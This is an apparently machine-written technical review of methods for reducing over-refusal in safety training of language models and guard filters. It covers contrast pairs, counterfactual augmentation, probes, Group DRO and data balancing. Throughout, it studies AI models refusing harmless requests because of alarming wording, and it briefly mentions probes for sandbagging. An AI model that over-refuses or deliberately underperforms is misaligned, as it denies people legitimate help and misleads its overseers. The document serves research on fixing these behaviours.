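| Rule | "Kill" or "stop" a frozen process | "Hack my partner's phone" or "read her messages without her noticing" | "Kill" a frozen process or my neighbour |
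|---|---|---|---|
| Word rule | Refuses one | Refuses one | Refuses both |
| Refuse everything | Refuses both | Refuses both | Refuses both |
| Answer everything | Answers both | Answers both | Answers both |
| Correct decisions | Answers both | Refuses both | Refuses only the second |

The word rule can be detected with the same-meaning pairs, but the two constant rules, always refusing and always helping, can be detected only with the contrast pair. The contrast pair also needs labels showing which request to refuse, because a model that helped with killing the neighbour and refused to help with killing the process would also treat the two requests differently.

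The training data needs contrast pairs, in which harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Ordinary harmless requests are not an adequate substitute. If the added requests are questions about boiled eggs, a model can answer all of them and be consistent on every harmful pair while still refusing anything that contains an alarming word or looks like a disguise.

One way to use both kinds of pair is to apply the refusal score s from the work by Wu and colleagues described earlier, which is positive when the model leans towards refusing. The loss could be

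label loss + λ · (s(x) − s(x′))² + μ · max(0, m − s(x⁺) + s(x⁻))

Here x and x′ have the same meaning, while x⁺ and x⁻ are the harmful and harmless members of a contrast pair. The last term, the contrast term, is zero once the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one by at least a margin m. If the model refuses every request with the same score, the consistency term is zero but the contrast term equals μ · m, so the model can no longer minimize the penalties by ignoring the request.

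The squared difference is symmetric, so, as with V-REx, the model can reduce the difference by moving the correct decision towards the wrong one. Treating the score of the correctly handled phrasing as fixed, as AIR does with its anchors, would prevent that. The harm label identifies which phrasing the model handled correctly.

Contrast pairs alone are not enough either. A model trained on "kill a process" and "kill my neighbour" could learn to refuse whenever "kill" appears with a word for a person. It would then refuse "How can I kill time with my neighbour?" but answer a request for help murdering someone if it avoided the word "kill". Same-meaning pairs would penalize both mistakes if they included these phrasings.

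## Adding the missing examples and keeping the average loss

A developer can add contrast pairs to the training data as ordinary examples and keep minimizing the average loss, without a penalty. In the thousand requests, the word rule has the lower average error only because so few requests are exceptions to it. If the developer adds m harmless requests in alarming wording, the word rule makes 75 + m errors and the meaning rule makes 100 + 0.1m, so the meaning rule has the lower average error once m reaches 28.

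The result depends on which 28 requests the developer adds. Suppose they all contain the word "process", which also appears in 15 of the original 25 but in none of the harmful requests. A model could then keep the word rule and add one exception for alarming requests that contain "process". This patched rule gets 60 of the 1,028 requests wrong (5.8%), namely the 50 harmful requests in plain wording and 10 harmless ones in alarming wording. The meaning rule still gets 10% wrong, so the average loss favours the patched rule.

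### Harmless remnants of harmful requests

Xue and colleagues derived their extra requests from the harmful training requests. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as the mention of creating a video, and may also open with "Can you help me". Training on refusals links these harmless parts to refusal along with the harmful ones. The researchers call the harmless parts refusal triggers.

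GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each harmful request, then rewrote the request, changing only what was necessary to remove the harm. For example, it turned a request for how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents into one for how to open the cabinet and retrieve them "legally and securely". The researchers then gave GPT-4o the new request and repeated the process if GPT-4o did not answer it.

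An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B refused 3.63% of these remnants before safety training and 100% after fine-tuning on refusals alone. The second figure is weak evidence about the remnants in particular, because a model that has seen only refusals may refuse almost anything. It also refused 96.39% of loose rewordings that had lost much of the original content. When the training data also included generic harmless instructions, the model refused 71.37% of the remnants but only 45.38% of the loose rewordings.

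The proposed remedy is to pair the remnants with helpful answers and use them as the harmless part of the training data. The table compares 248 such requests with about 22,000 generic instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

| Llama 3 8B, uncensored | Before safety training | With 22,000 generic requests | With 248 matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: everyday questions (Koala) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
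| Refused: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Refused: harmless half of JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Refused: hard subset of OR-Bench | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Answered: harmful requests in SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| Answered: harmful requests in HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

Training on the matched requests made the model refuse far less often on every harmless test, but it also answered harmful requests slightly more often. This increase was larger with reinforcement learning, where the model answered 25.33% of SORRY-Bench requests with the matched data and 8.22% with the generic data. Much of the over-refusal remained. The model still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts, over three times as many as before safety training.

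The generic data may be a weak baseline, because a model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems after seeing 22,000 ordinary instructions was probably trained poorly in some other respect. In a more convincing comparison, the researchers replaced the 248 requests with rewordings that could each drop one entity, event or action. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% to 54.56%, nearly as high as with the generic data, while the share of SORRY-Bench requests answered fell to 3.46%. The rewordings come from the same source, so the closeness of the match seems to matter a great deal.

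All these figures depend on keyword matching. Xue and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". A model that declined without using such a phrase would seem more helpful and less safe than it was.

### Changing the replies

Such models exist and refuse fewer harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the training requests fixed and changed only the replies to the harmful ones. These replies usually open with a refusal statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot…") and then give a reason. Kim and Kim moved, removed or replaced the statement, and fine-tuned four base models on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 general instructions from Alpaca.

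A larger model classified the replies, counting evasive or partial answers to harmless questions as refusals. Its labels for harmless questions agreed well with human raters' labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Reply to harmful requests in training | XSTest, harmless answered | MaliciousInstruct, harmful answered |
|---|---|---|
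| Refusal statement, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| Refusal statement only | 48% | 2% |
| Reason, then refusal statement | 60% | 4% |
| Reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then reason | 55% | 2% |

Leaving out the refusal statement nearly doubled the share of harmless questions that the model answered. The model also answered a few more harmful requests on MaliciousInstruct, but its rate on AdvBench stayed at 2%. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, it complied with 20% on average after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on statements and reasons. Reply length does not explain the result, because training on reasons cut to one sentence, about as long as a refusal statement, still led to many more answers to harmless questions than training on the statement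 did.

Opening replies to harmful requests with "Thank you for asking!" did almost as much damage as opening them with an apology, even though the phrase does not refuse anything. In training it appeared only before these replies, so it worked as a label for harmful requests. The label was probably harmful because a model can choose between a fixed opening and an ordinary answer from a few alarming words, but must use more of the request to predict what is wrong with it. The refusal score proposed earlier as a loss for Group DRO also depends on the first token of the reply, so it might encourage the same shortcut.

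Kim and Kim also deliberately created a lexical confound. They used the reason-only replies but added a refusal statement whenever the request contained one chosen word, such as "shoot". This affected about 51 of the 256 replies. They repeated the experiment for five words and tested each model on 50 harmless questions per word.

The model with statements on "shoot" requests answered 72% of harmless questions containing "shoot", while the four models with statements on other words answered 88% to 90%. The effect was in the same direction for all five words, though for "money" the difference was only three questions (36% against 42%). About 50 examples were evidently enough to tie refusals to a particular word.

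The training requests, and therefore the four groups of harm and wording, are identical in every row of the table, but over-refusal ranges from 20% to 61%. A developer testing a new training objective should first choose the replies carefully, or the objective may get credit for correcting a problem that better replies would have avoided.

### Counterfactual data augmentation

Rewriting a harmful request into a harmless one is a form of counterfactual data augmentation, which means editing a training example just enough to change its correct label, then adding the edited version with the new label. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) applied this to SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair, and so could not do the task properly, still got 69% of the labels right. When the training data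 included edited pairs, it got 44%.

Training on edited examples also reduced the amount of data needed to classify edited pairs. A model trained on 8,300 examples, four fifths of them edited, classified 67.1% of edited pairs correctly, compared with 64.3% for a model trained on 500,000 original examples. On original pairs, however, the model trained on the larger dataset was far more accurate, at 90.4% compared with 73.5%.

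Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why such edits can also do harm. Suppose a linear model has three sets of input features: reliable features that the editors change (r₁), reliable features that they leave alone (r₂), and spurious features (s). Each edit moves r₁ to values typical of the other label and keeps r₂ and s the same. In the combined data, r₂ and s occur equally with both labels, so the model gives both of them zero weight, which is correct for s but loses the useful information in r₂.

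If μ₁ is the mean of r₁ for one label, and all the reliable features together have a squared mean of 1, the model does worse than one trained without any edits when

‖μ₁‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.77

In this simple case, the edits therefore have to cover about three quarters of the reliable signal before they are sure to help.

Experiments on SNLI gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 versions in which people had only inserted words. This model's accuracy on new insertions was 79.3%, against 74.9% for a model trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. On pairs that people had edited by adding or removing a negation, the model trained on insertions scored 55.0% and the one trained on unedited pairs scored 69.3%. Using more types of edit with the same number of examples improved accuracy on a different dataset, MultiNLI. Beyond about 2,000 examples, training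 on unedited pairs gave better results on MultiNLI than training on edited pairs.

For refusals, contrast pairs that change only the object of "kill" would be similarly narrow.

Edits can even strengthen a confound. Negation words already tended to accompany contradictions in SNLI, as in MultiNLI, and the edited data strengthened the association. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 63.3% without the edits and 55.7% with them.

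### When a model writes the edits

Human edits are expensive, so developers often use a language model instead. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human and model edits as training data for classifiers that detect sexism and hate speech. Human edits improved accuracy on new datasets the most, followed by ChatGPT's edits. Two weaker generators often failed to change the label. For example, one turned a sexist remark about female engineering teachers into an equally sexist one about "female managers teachers". This failure would be worse in refusal training, because the edited request would still be harmful and the model would learn to answer it.

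Xue and colleagues reduced this risk by asking GPT-4o to answer each rewritten request. But this check also filters out harmless requests that GPT-4o wrongly refuses, which are some of the most useful ones to add.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a similar filter. Its training data include harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, with answers written by the model being trained. The researchers sampled four replies to each prompt and kept the prompt if at least one reply was not a refusal. An 8-billion-parameter model refused in 17.5% of its replies, and 91% of the prompts passed the filter.

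Four refusals were recorded for 9% of the prompts, compared with about 0.1% if the refusals had been spread evenly. These discarded prompts account for roughly half of all refusals (9 of the 17.5 percentage points). The filter therefore removes the prompts on which the model most needs training. Using another model's answers would keep those prompts in the data.

### Probes that count keywords

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Developers use probes to detect harmful requests with little compute. Probes are also convenient for testing added data, because training one takes only a few hundred examples.

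Probes trained without contrast pairs learn poor shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful datasets from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. A Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on the ForbiddenQuestions dataset caught only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. It may have learned to tell questions from commands, since AdvBench and the ordinary instructions both consist mainly of commands.

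The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. Most of the errors disappeared after GPT-4o rephrased the requests more freely, so the probes had relied on sentence patterns as well as vocabulary. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest.

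*The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUC of such probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A probe with no information would have an AUC of 0.5, whereas a value below 0.10 means that the probes ranked most pairs the wrong way round. The effect is smaller for some other behaviours. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, filtering out the text that gave the behaviour away lowered the AUC by 8 to 38 points for probes that detect bias, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

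*The Illusion of Intent* proposes Contrastive Intent Probing as a remedy, which trains a probe on pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. In a small pilot, this substantially improved results on same-vocabulary pairs.

A larger experiment tested whether the benefit of such pairs carries over to other data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained ordinary probes on the 450 prompts of XSTest, where the harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. On XSTest prompt types left out of training, the probes for four base models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier had 0.73. On OR-Bench, the probes had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, while the text-only classifier had 0.64.

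At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Some of the OR-Bench flags may be correct, given the doubts about its labels. But a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. The probes learned something beyond vocabulary from the pairs, but much of it applied only to XSTest. Fine-tuning might generalize better because, unlike a probe, it can change a model's representations.

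### Confounds nobody thought of

A developer usually has to know what a confound is to write a counterexample to it. Adding harmless prompts with attack-related words, for example, would not have removed the position shortcut in the prompt injection defences. Group annotations and same-meaning pairs have the same limitation.

The remnant method partly avoids the need to list confounds in advance. A remnant keeps everything in a harmful request except the harm, so it can serve as a counterexample to unlisted confounds, such as the phrase "Can you help me" or an unusual format. Adding a broad range of examples can help in a similar way, as Aegis2's extra safe responses may have done for guard models.

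But generated text also has its own patterns. GPT-4o wrote all the remnants, while the harmful requests came from an existing dataset. If many remnants contain "legally", a model can learn to answer any request that includes the word. The benchmarks of harmful requests in the study would not reveal this, because they contain few requests described as legal. A developer could check by adding "legally and securely" to harmful requests and seeing whether the model still refuses them.

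A more general check is to train a classifier to distinguish generated harmless requests from harmless requests that people wrote. If it succeeds easily, the generated ones have a recognizable style, which the refusal model could use as a sign that a request is harmless. Rewriting the harmful requests with the same generator, without changing their meaning, would make that style less informative.

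Some of the context that determines harm is missing from the text. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) shows that augmentation can fail to produce the intended invariance when the generator fills in the most likely context for each example. "How do I get into this account without the password?" could come from the account's owner or from a thief. If the generator always treats the speaker as the owner, it will write only innocent variations, and a model trained on them may learn that such requests are always safe.

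## How these methods compare with well-tuned average-loss training

On the bird photographs, Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% for average-loss training and 90.5% for their best version of Group DRO. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated the comparison with the same amount of tuning for both methods and got 85.5% and 87.1%. The gap shrank from about 30 points to less than 2, mostly because average-loss training did better.

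A new objective for refusal training should have to beat tuned ERM, meaning average-loss training for which the developer chose the hyperparameters, stopping point and sampling as carefully as for the new objective, using the same validation data.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

The search budget is the number of settings a researcher tries for each method. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) searched over several settings for Group DRO but did not tune average-loss training for the worst group, which was reasonable for a study of what the models had learned. On the bird photographs, Group DRO scored 90.6% and average-loss training scored 68.8%. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method. Even when every method gets the same budget, a small one can mislead. On one of their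 datasets, the five best settings for one method gave worst-group accuracies ranging from 52.6% to 68.3%.

Model selection, or choosing which trained model to keep, can matter more than the objective. Idrissi and colleagues normally kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Selecting by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group test accuracy, averaged over four datasets, from 73.5% to 57.9% for average-loss training and from 80.5% to 65.6% for Group DRO. Group DRO selected by average accuracy thus did worse than average-loss training selected by worst-group accuracy. In the thousand-request example, a developer who selects by average error will keep a model that follows the word rule, even if an earlier checkpoint relied less on wording.

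The methods should also start from the same pretrained model. Izmailov and colleagues used average-loss training with a small correction to the last layer. They reached 97% on the birds when they started from ConvNeXt, a recent image model, and 91.1% when they started from the older model that most of these studies use.

The methods being compared should also have the same group information. Group DRO knows the group of every training example, so it should be compared with average-loss training that uses the same annotations to balance the data. Finally, each method needs several runs with different random seeds. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of Group DRO's result on the birds was 3.4 points over five runs, about twice its lead over average-loss training.

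### Balancing the thousand requests

Three common methods balance groups while keeping the average loss. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight that is larger for smaller groups. Balanced sampling draws equally from every group when filling a batch. Subsampling discards examples from larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest.

Each example in group g gets a weight of n/(4 · n_g), where n is the total number of examples and n_g is the group's size, so that each of the four groups has a quarter of the total weight. The 25 harmless requests with alarming wording each get a weight of 10, and the 50 harmful requests with plain wording each get a weight of 5.

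| Group | Requests | Weight | Weighted errors, word rule | Weighted errors, meaning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 450 | 0.56 | 0 | 25 |
| Harmful, plain wording | 50 | 5 | 250 | 25 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 25 | 10 | 250 | 25 |
| Harmless, plain wording | 475 | 0.53 | 0 | 25 |
| All requests | 1,000 | | 500 (50%) | 100 (10%) |

The word rule had the lower average error without the weights, 7.5% against 10%, but the meaning rule has a much lower average error once they are applied. Balanced sampling gives the same averages as weighting, because the average number of times it picks each request in 1,000 draws equals that request's weight. Subsampling leaves 25 requests in each group, 100 in all, and the word rule gets 50 of them wrong, while the meaning rule gets about 10 wrong.

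Half of the thousand requests are already harmful, so balancing the harm label alone would change nothing. The developer has to know about the wording to balance the data by that as well.

The three methods differ more once a network can memorize its training data. Weights then have little effect because they multiply losses that are close to zero, as they do in Group DRO. Subsampling avoids part of this problem because wording does not predict harm in the 100 remaining requests, so the network gains nothing from learning the word rule. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularization and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for balanced sampling, 10.3 for Group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling. They recommend trying subsampling first, partly for this reason and partly because it is fast.

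Balanced sampling behaves somewhat like subsampling when training stops early. After 1,000 balanced draws in the example, training has almost certainly used all 25 requests in the smallest group, but only about 41% of the 475 in the largest.

### Invariance penalties on DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the best-known test of invariance penalties against tuned ERM. DomainBed consists of seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. The researchers trained on all the domains but one and tested on the one left out. They compared nine methods, including IRM and a version of Group DRO that treats each domain as a group, and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each. They ran the whole study three times, with new settings and other random choices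 each time, and trained 45,900 networks in total.

When models were selected on validation data from the training domains, average-loss training had a mean accuracy of 67.0%, compared with 66.0% for IRM, 65.5% for Group DRO and 67.2% for the best method. No method beat average-loss training by more than one percentage point under any of the three selection rules tested. Most of the shortfall of IRM and Group DRO came from one large dataset, DomainNet, so on the other datasets they were about as accurate as average-loss training.

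Most of these datasets test whether a model handles a new visual style, not whether it ignores a confound. The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label to a different degree in each domain. IRM got 51.8% accuracy there, and average-loss training got 52.0%. With models selected on data from the test domain, IRM got 70.2% and average-loss training got 58.5%.

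Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject selection on the test domain as a valid benchmark because, in their setting, nobody has data from that domain in advance. But a developer of refusal training could have something similar, a validation set in which alarming wording is equally common in harmful and harmless requests. The result on Colored MNIST suggests that an invariance penalty might be useful with such a set and nearly useless without one. Nobody seems to have tested this fairly on refusals. The experiment in which V-REx made safety training worse included no reported tuning for it.

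### Simple balancing against Group DRO

Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods on the photographs of birds and faces, on MultiNLI, and on CivilComments, a set of comments from online forums. Every figure in the table is a worst-group accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Training | Faces | Birds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
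| Balanced sampling by label only | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Balanced sampling by group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the best mean only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group DRO and balanced sampling by group both average 81.3%, and differences between methods that use group labels are within the variation between runs.

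On MultiNLI, however, Group DRO beats balanced sampling by more than 8 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because the confound is mild. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain one of the four negation words, so a model has to learn other features anyway. Balancing all six groups is a drastic response to a mild confound, because subsampling keeps only 9,126 of 206,175 pairs and balanced sampling with early stopping also leaves much of the data unseen. Group DRO can instead adjust its weights to the losses. This explanation is a conjecture, but it is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that fixed equal weights did no better on MultiNLI than average-loss training.

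Alarming wording may be much rarer in a chat model's training data than in the thousand requests, where 475 have it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 examples, of which 5% are harmful, and the four groups contain 4,500, 500, 250 and 94,750 requests in the same order as before. Less than 5% of the requests now have alarming wording. Subsampling would keep only 1,000 requests, and balanced sampling would reduce the share of ordinary requests in each batch from 95% to 25%. A model trained this way might become less helpful for reasons unrelated to refusals. In this respect, MultiNLI is a better guide to such a mixture than the bird dataset is.

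### CivilComments

CivilComments is the closest of these datasets to a safety guard's task, because the model must decide whether a comment is toxic. The confound is whether the comment mentions one of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. A model that learns to treat these mentions as signs of toxicity will flag harmless comments about those groups.

The confound is much weaker in these comments than in the thousand requests. Of the comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. A model that labeled comments toxic if they mentioned an identity and harmless otherwise would be wrong 38% of the time, while one that labeled every comment harmless would be wrong 11% of the time. Average-loss training therefore does not favor a rule based only on identity mentions here. Even the smallest of the four groups has 12,731 comments.

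Much of the problem seems to be that toxic comments are rare. Balancing the toxic and harmless labels, with no information about identities, raised worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 67.5%. Balancing the four groups raised it to 72.0%. More than half of the gain thus came from balancing the labels, which would have no effect on the thousand requests.

Group DRO scored 69.9%, slightly lower than balanced sampling, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a later benchmark with a different tuning procedure, both scored 72.5%. So on the text task closest to a guard's, group annotations helped considerably, but the worst-group objective gave no further improvement.

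### Retraining only the last layer

A network can contain the right information and give it too little weight. Llama 2, which refused to discuss killing time and then listed ways to pass it, appeared to be in this position. Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a correction for classifiers called deep feature reweighting, or last-layer retraining. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the average loss as usual.
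2. Discard its final linear layer, which turns the internal features into a verdict, and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new final layer by logistic regression on held-out data with equal numbers from every group.

For stability, the procedure fits ten such layers on different balanced subsets and averages their weights.

Izmailov and colleagues used last-layer retraining to find out where Group DRO's advantage comes from. On the bird dataset, Group DRO had led average-loss training by 90.6% to 68.8%. After they retrained the last layer of both models, Group DRO scored 90% and average-loss training scored 91.1%. They tested six datasets, including MultiNLI and CivilComments, and no group-robust method kept a lead of more than one or two points on any of them. They conclude that these methods mostly improve how the final layer weights its features, and that average-loss training learns features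 about as good. Last-layer retraining is still average-loss training with group annotations, but it needs the annotations only for the held-out data.

Retraining only the last layer may not fully correct a model's reliance on spurious features. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared only next to benign ones. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, making them the new worst group, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 13 points. Some neurons also responded to the lesion when it was alone but to the patch when there was one. Retraining the last layer can only change the weight given to such a neuron, so it can't reduce the effect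 of the patch without also reducing the effect of the lesion.

A safety guard often has a final layer of this kind, so a developer could try the method in minutes. The method is harder to apply to a chat model, whose final layer produces every token of every reply. The closest equivalent is a probe like those Tsatsos trained on XSTest, but much of what those probes learned did not carry over to OR-Bench. A chat model may contain good features for the decision, but 450 contrasting prompts were not enough to find a weighting of them that worked elsewhere.

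### Do these benchmarks rank methods reliably?

In 2023, Yang and colleagues released SubpopBench, which compares 22 methods on image and text datasets whose groups differ in size or in how well an attribute predicts the label. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) reanalyzed its results and found that which methods perform well often depends on the dataset. For example, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset.

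They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Average-loss training should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and datasets that pose similar problems should rank the methods similarly. To say how similar two problems are, they measure how much of a dataset's difficulty comes from the confound:

K = log( P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | average-loss model) )

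A high K means that a model trained with balanced weights predicts the worst group much better than an ordinary model does. K was 1.32 for the bird dataset, 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI, where reweighting made predictions for the worst group slightly worse.

MultiNLI failed the last requirement, because its agreement with other datasets did not depend on how close their K values were. This matters because MultiNLI provides the strongest evidence for Group DRO on text. But the verdict is open to doubt. Bell and colleagues warn that K values from a language model and an image model are not comparable, yet they must have judged MultiNLI largely against image datasets, because CivilComments is the only other text dataset in the collection.

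Group DRO does have an advantage on MultiNLI, which Sagawa and colleagues, Idrissi and colleagues, and SubpopBench all found. But the critique casts doubt on whether the same ranking would hold on another dataset, including one for refusals.

Group DRO was the best method when Bell and colleagues averaged over all the datasets, but resampling, a form of balanced sampling, was best once they left out the datasets that failed their tests. Resampling beat Group DRO on six of nine datasets, though by less than one point on three of those.

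For a new dataset, they suggest calculating K and using whichever method did best on the benchmark with the closest value. In six of eight trials, this gave better results than Group DRO, the method with the best average over all the datasets. But calculating K requires training both an ordinary model and a reweighted one. For a small safety guard, a developer could then train a third model with Group DRO and compare all three directly.

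### When the smallest groups have eight examples

Most of these datasets contain more than a thousand examples of their rarest group, although the bird dataset has only 56. Delzer and Bender (2026) used far less data in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Eight of their nine image datasets had 800 training images, with 8 in each of the smallest groups, and 200 validation images, with 2 in each of those groups. They trained one biased model per dataset and then applied several corrections to it.

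Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than last-layer retraining on seven of the nine datasets. The average worst-group accuracy across all nine was 22% before correction, 36% after last-layer retraining and 48% with Group DRO. Group DRO had the higher group-averaged accuracy on only five datasets.

The comparison put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender had no images to spare for a held-out set, so they reused training images, usually 32. In most cases the biased model had already memorized these, which left almost no loss to learn from. Group DRO could change every layer and ran for several hundred passes with strong regularization. On the one dataset with larger groups, 93 images in each, last-layer retraining did better. The study did not test training the whole network with balanced sampling, so it cannot show whether Group DRO succeeded because of its objective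 or because it retrained all the layers on balanced groups.

The most successful correction overall generated new training images, and its worst-group accuracy averaged 63%. It altered each training image just enough to change the biased model's prediction, used a second model to assign the correct label, and added the images on which the two models disagreed to the training set. The second model was trained on balanced data, which gave this method information that the others lacked. Still, the result is consistent with findings on refusal data, where adding well-matched examples had large effects.

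With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender consider model selection unreliable under these conditions, and some methods did better with inaccurate group labels than with correct ones. The problem is only slightly smaller for the thousand requests. If the developer sets aside a fifth of them for validation, the smallest group has five validation requests, and one changed verdict moves its accuracy by 20 points, which would be enough to reverse most of the comparisons in this literature.

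### A direct test on safety filters

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) report the closest direct test of Group DRO for this purpose in *Not Safe for All*. They studied filters that screen prompts to image generators. They had GPT-5.4 translate 2,216 toxic and 2,400 harmless prompts from Standard American English, each into five other varieties: African American, Chicano, Colloquial Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English.

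Existing filters flagged prompts in some dialects more often than prompts in standard English, and prompts in others less often. NSFW-T, an open filter, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service caught 30.0% of the toxic prompts in standard English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

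To test whether a filter was simply reacting to unfamiliar text, the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until their embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) had moved as far as the translations had. Typos matched to Chicano English changed NSFW-T's false-alarm rate by only 0.1 points, compared with 28 for the dialect. This comparison is close to the counterfactual test for wording described earlier, provided the translations kept the meaning.

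Kim and colleagues then trained their own filters to see what would reduce the difference. They used DistilBERT, a small language model, and kept the amount of training data fixed while varying the share in standard English. The six varieties and two labels made twelve groups. They trained one filter with the average loss on ordinary batches, another with the average loss on batches drawn equally from every group, and a third with the Group DRO objective on batches balanced the same way. Unlike most comparisons, this design separates the effect of the sampling from that of the objective. The table shows worst-group accuracy over ten seeds.

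| Standard English in training | Average loss | Average loss, balanced sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 99.12% | 99.91% | 99.95% |
| 98.5% | 99.88% | 99.88% | 99.92% |
| 99.0% | 99.54% | 99.65% | 99.92% |
| 99.5% | 84.58% | 90.79% | 91.50% |
| 100% | 68.17% | | |

At 99.5%, balanced sampling gained about 6 points and Group DRO added another 0.7. The paper attributes most of the improvement to the sampling. But the standard deviations in that row are between 16 and 20 points, because some runs collapsed while others did well. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference between any two methods is about 8 points. The gain from balanced sampling is smaller than that, and the gain from the worst-group objective is much smaller, so the experiment gives no sign that the objective helps and can't establish that balancing does.

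The row also describes an extreme case. The training set has about 4,150 prompts, so 0.5% of it is roughly 20 prompts, or two for each combination of dialect and label. Balanced sampling would draw each one about 500 times over the three passes of training. A model can memorize two prompts long before that, which leaves Group DRO almost no loss to reweight. All three methods were already nearly perfect at 99.0%, with about four prompts in each group.

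The researchers used the same fixed settings for all the filters and kept the final checkpoint in every run. This treated the methods equally but didn't tune any of them. Group DRO ran without the strong regularization or group-size adjustment that helped it on the bird photographs, so its result might improve with them.

Two features of the data also limit what the experiment can show about refusals. Kim and colleagues varied how common each dialect was but did not make dialect predict harm, so they tested the effect of scarce groups, not of a lexical confound. The near-perfect scores suggest that the task was easy. GPT-5.4 expanded the harmless prompts from image captions, with instructions to add photographic terms such as "35mm lens", while the toxic prompts came from a different collection. A filter could therefore learn to treat camera vocabulary as a sign of a harmless prompt. Some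 translations replaced that vocabulary with everyday language, which might explain why nearly all the errors were false alarms on harmless dialect prompts. No native speakers checked the translations, although back-translation suggested that nearly all kept their meaning.

### When worst-group training wins

When groups combine a label with a confound, Group DRO usually beats plain average-loss training, even after careful tuning of both. In the experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, it led by 7 points on average and by nearly 9 on CivilComments. DomainBed supports the claim that Group DRO is no better than plain training, but only for groups that are sources of data. There is more support for the claim that it is no better than average-loss training with the same group labels. Balanced sampling or subsampling matched Group DRO on three of the four datasets Idrissi and colleagues used, and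 balanced sampling matched it in the dialect experiment.

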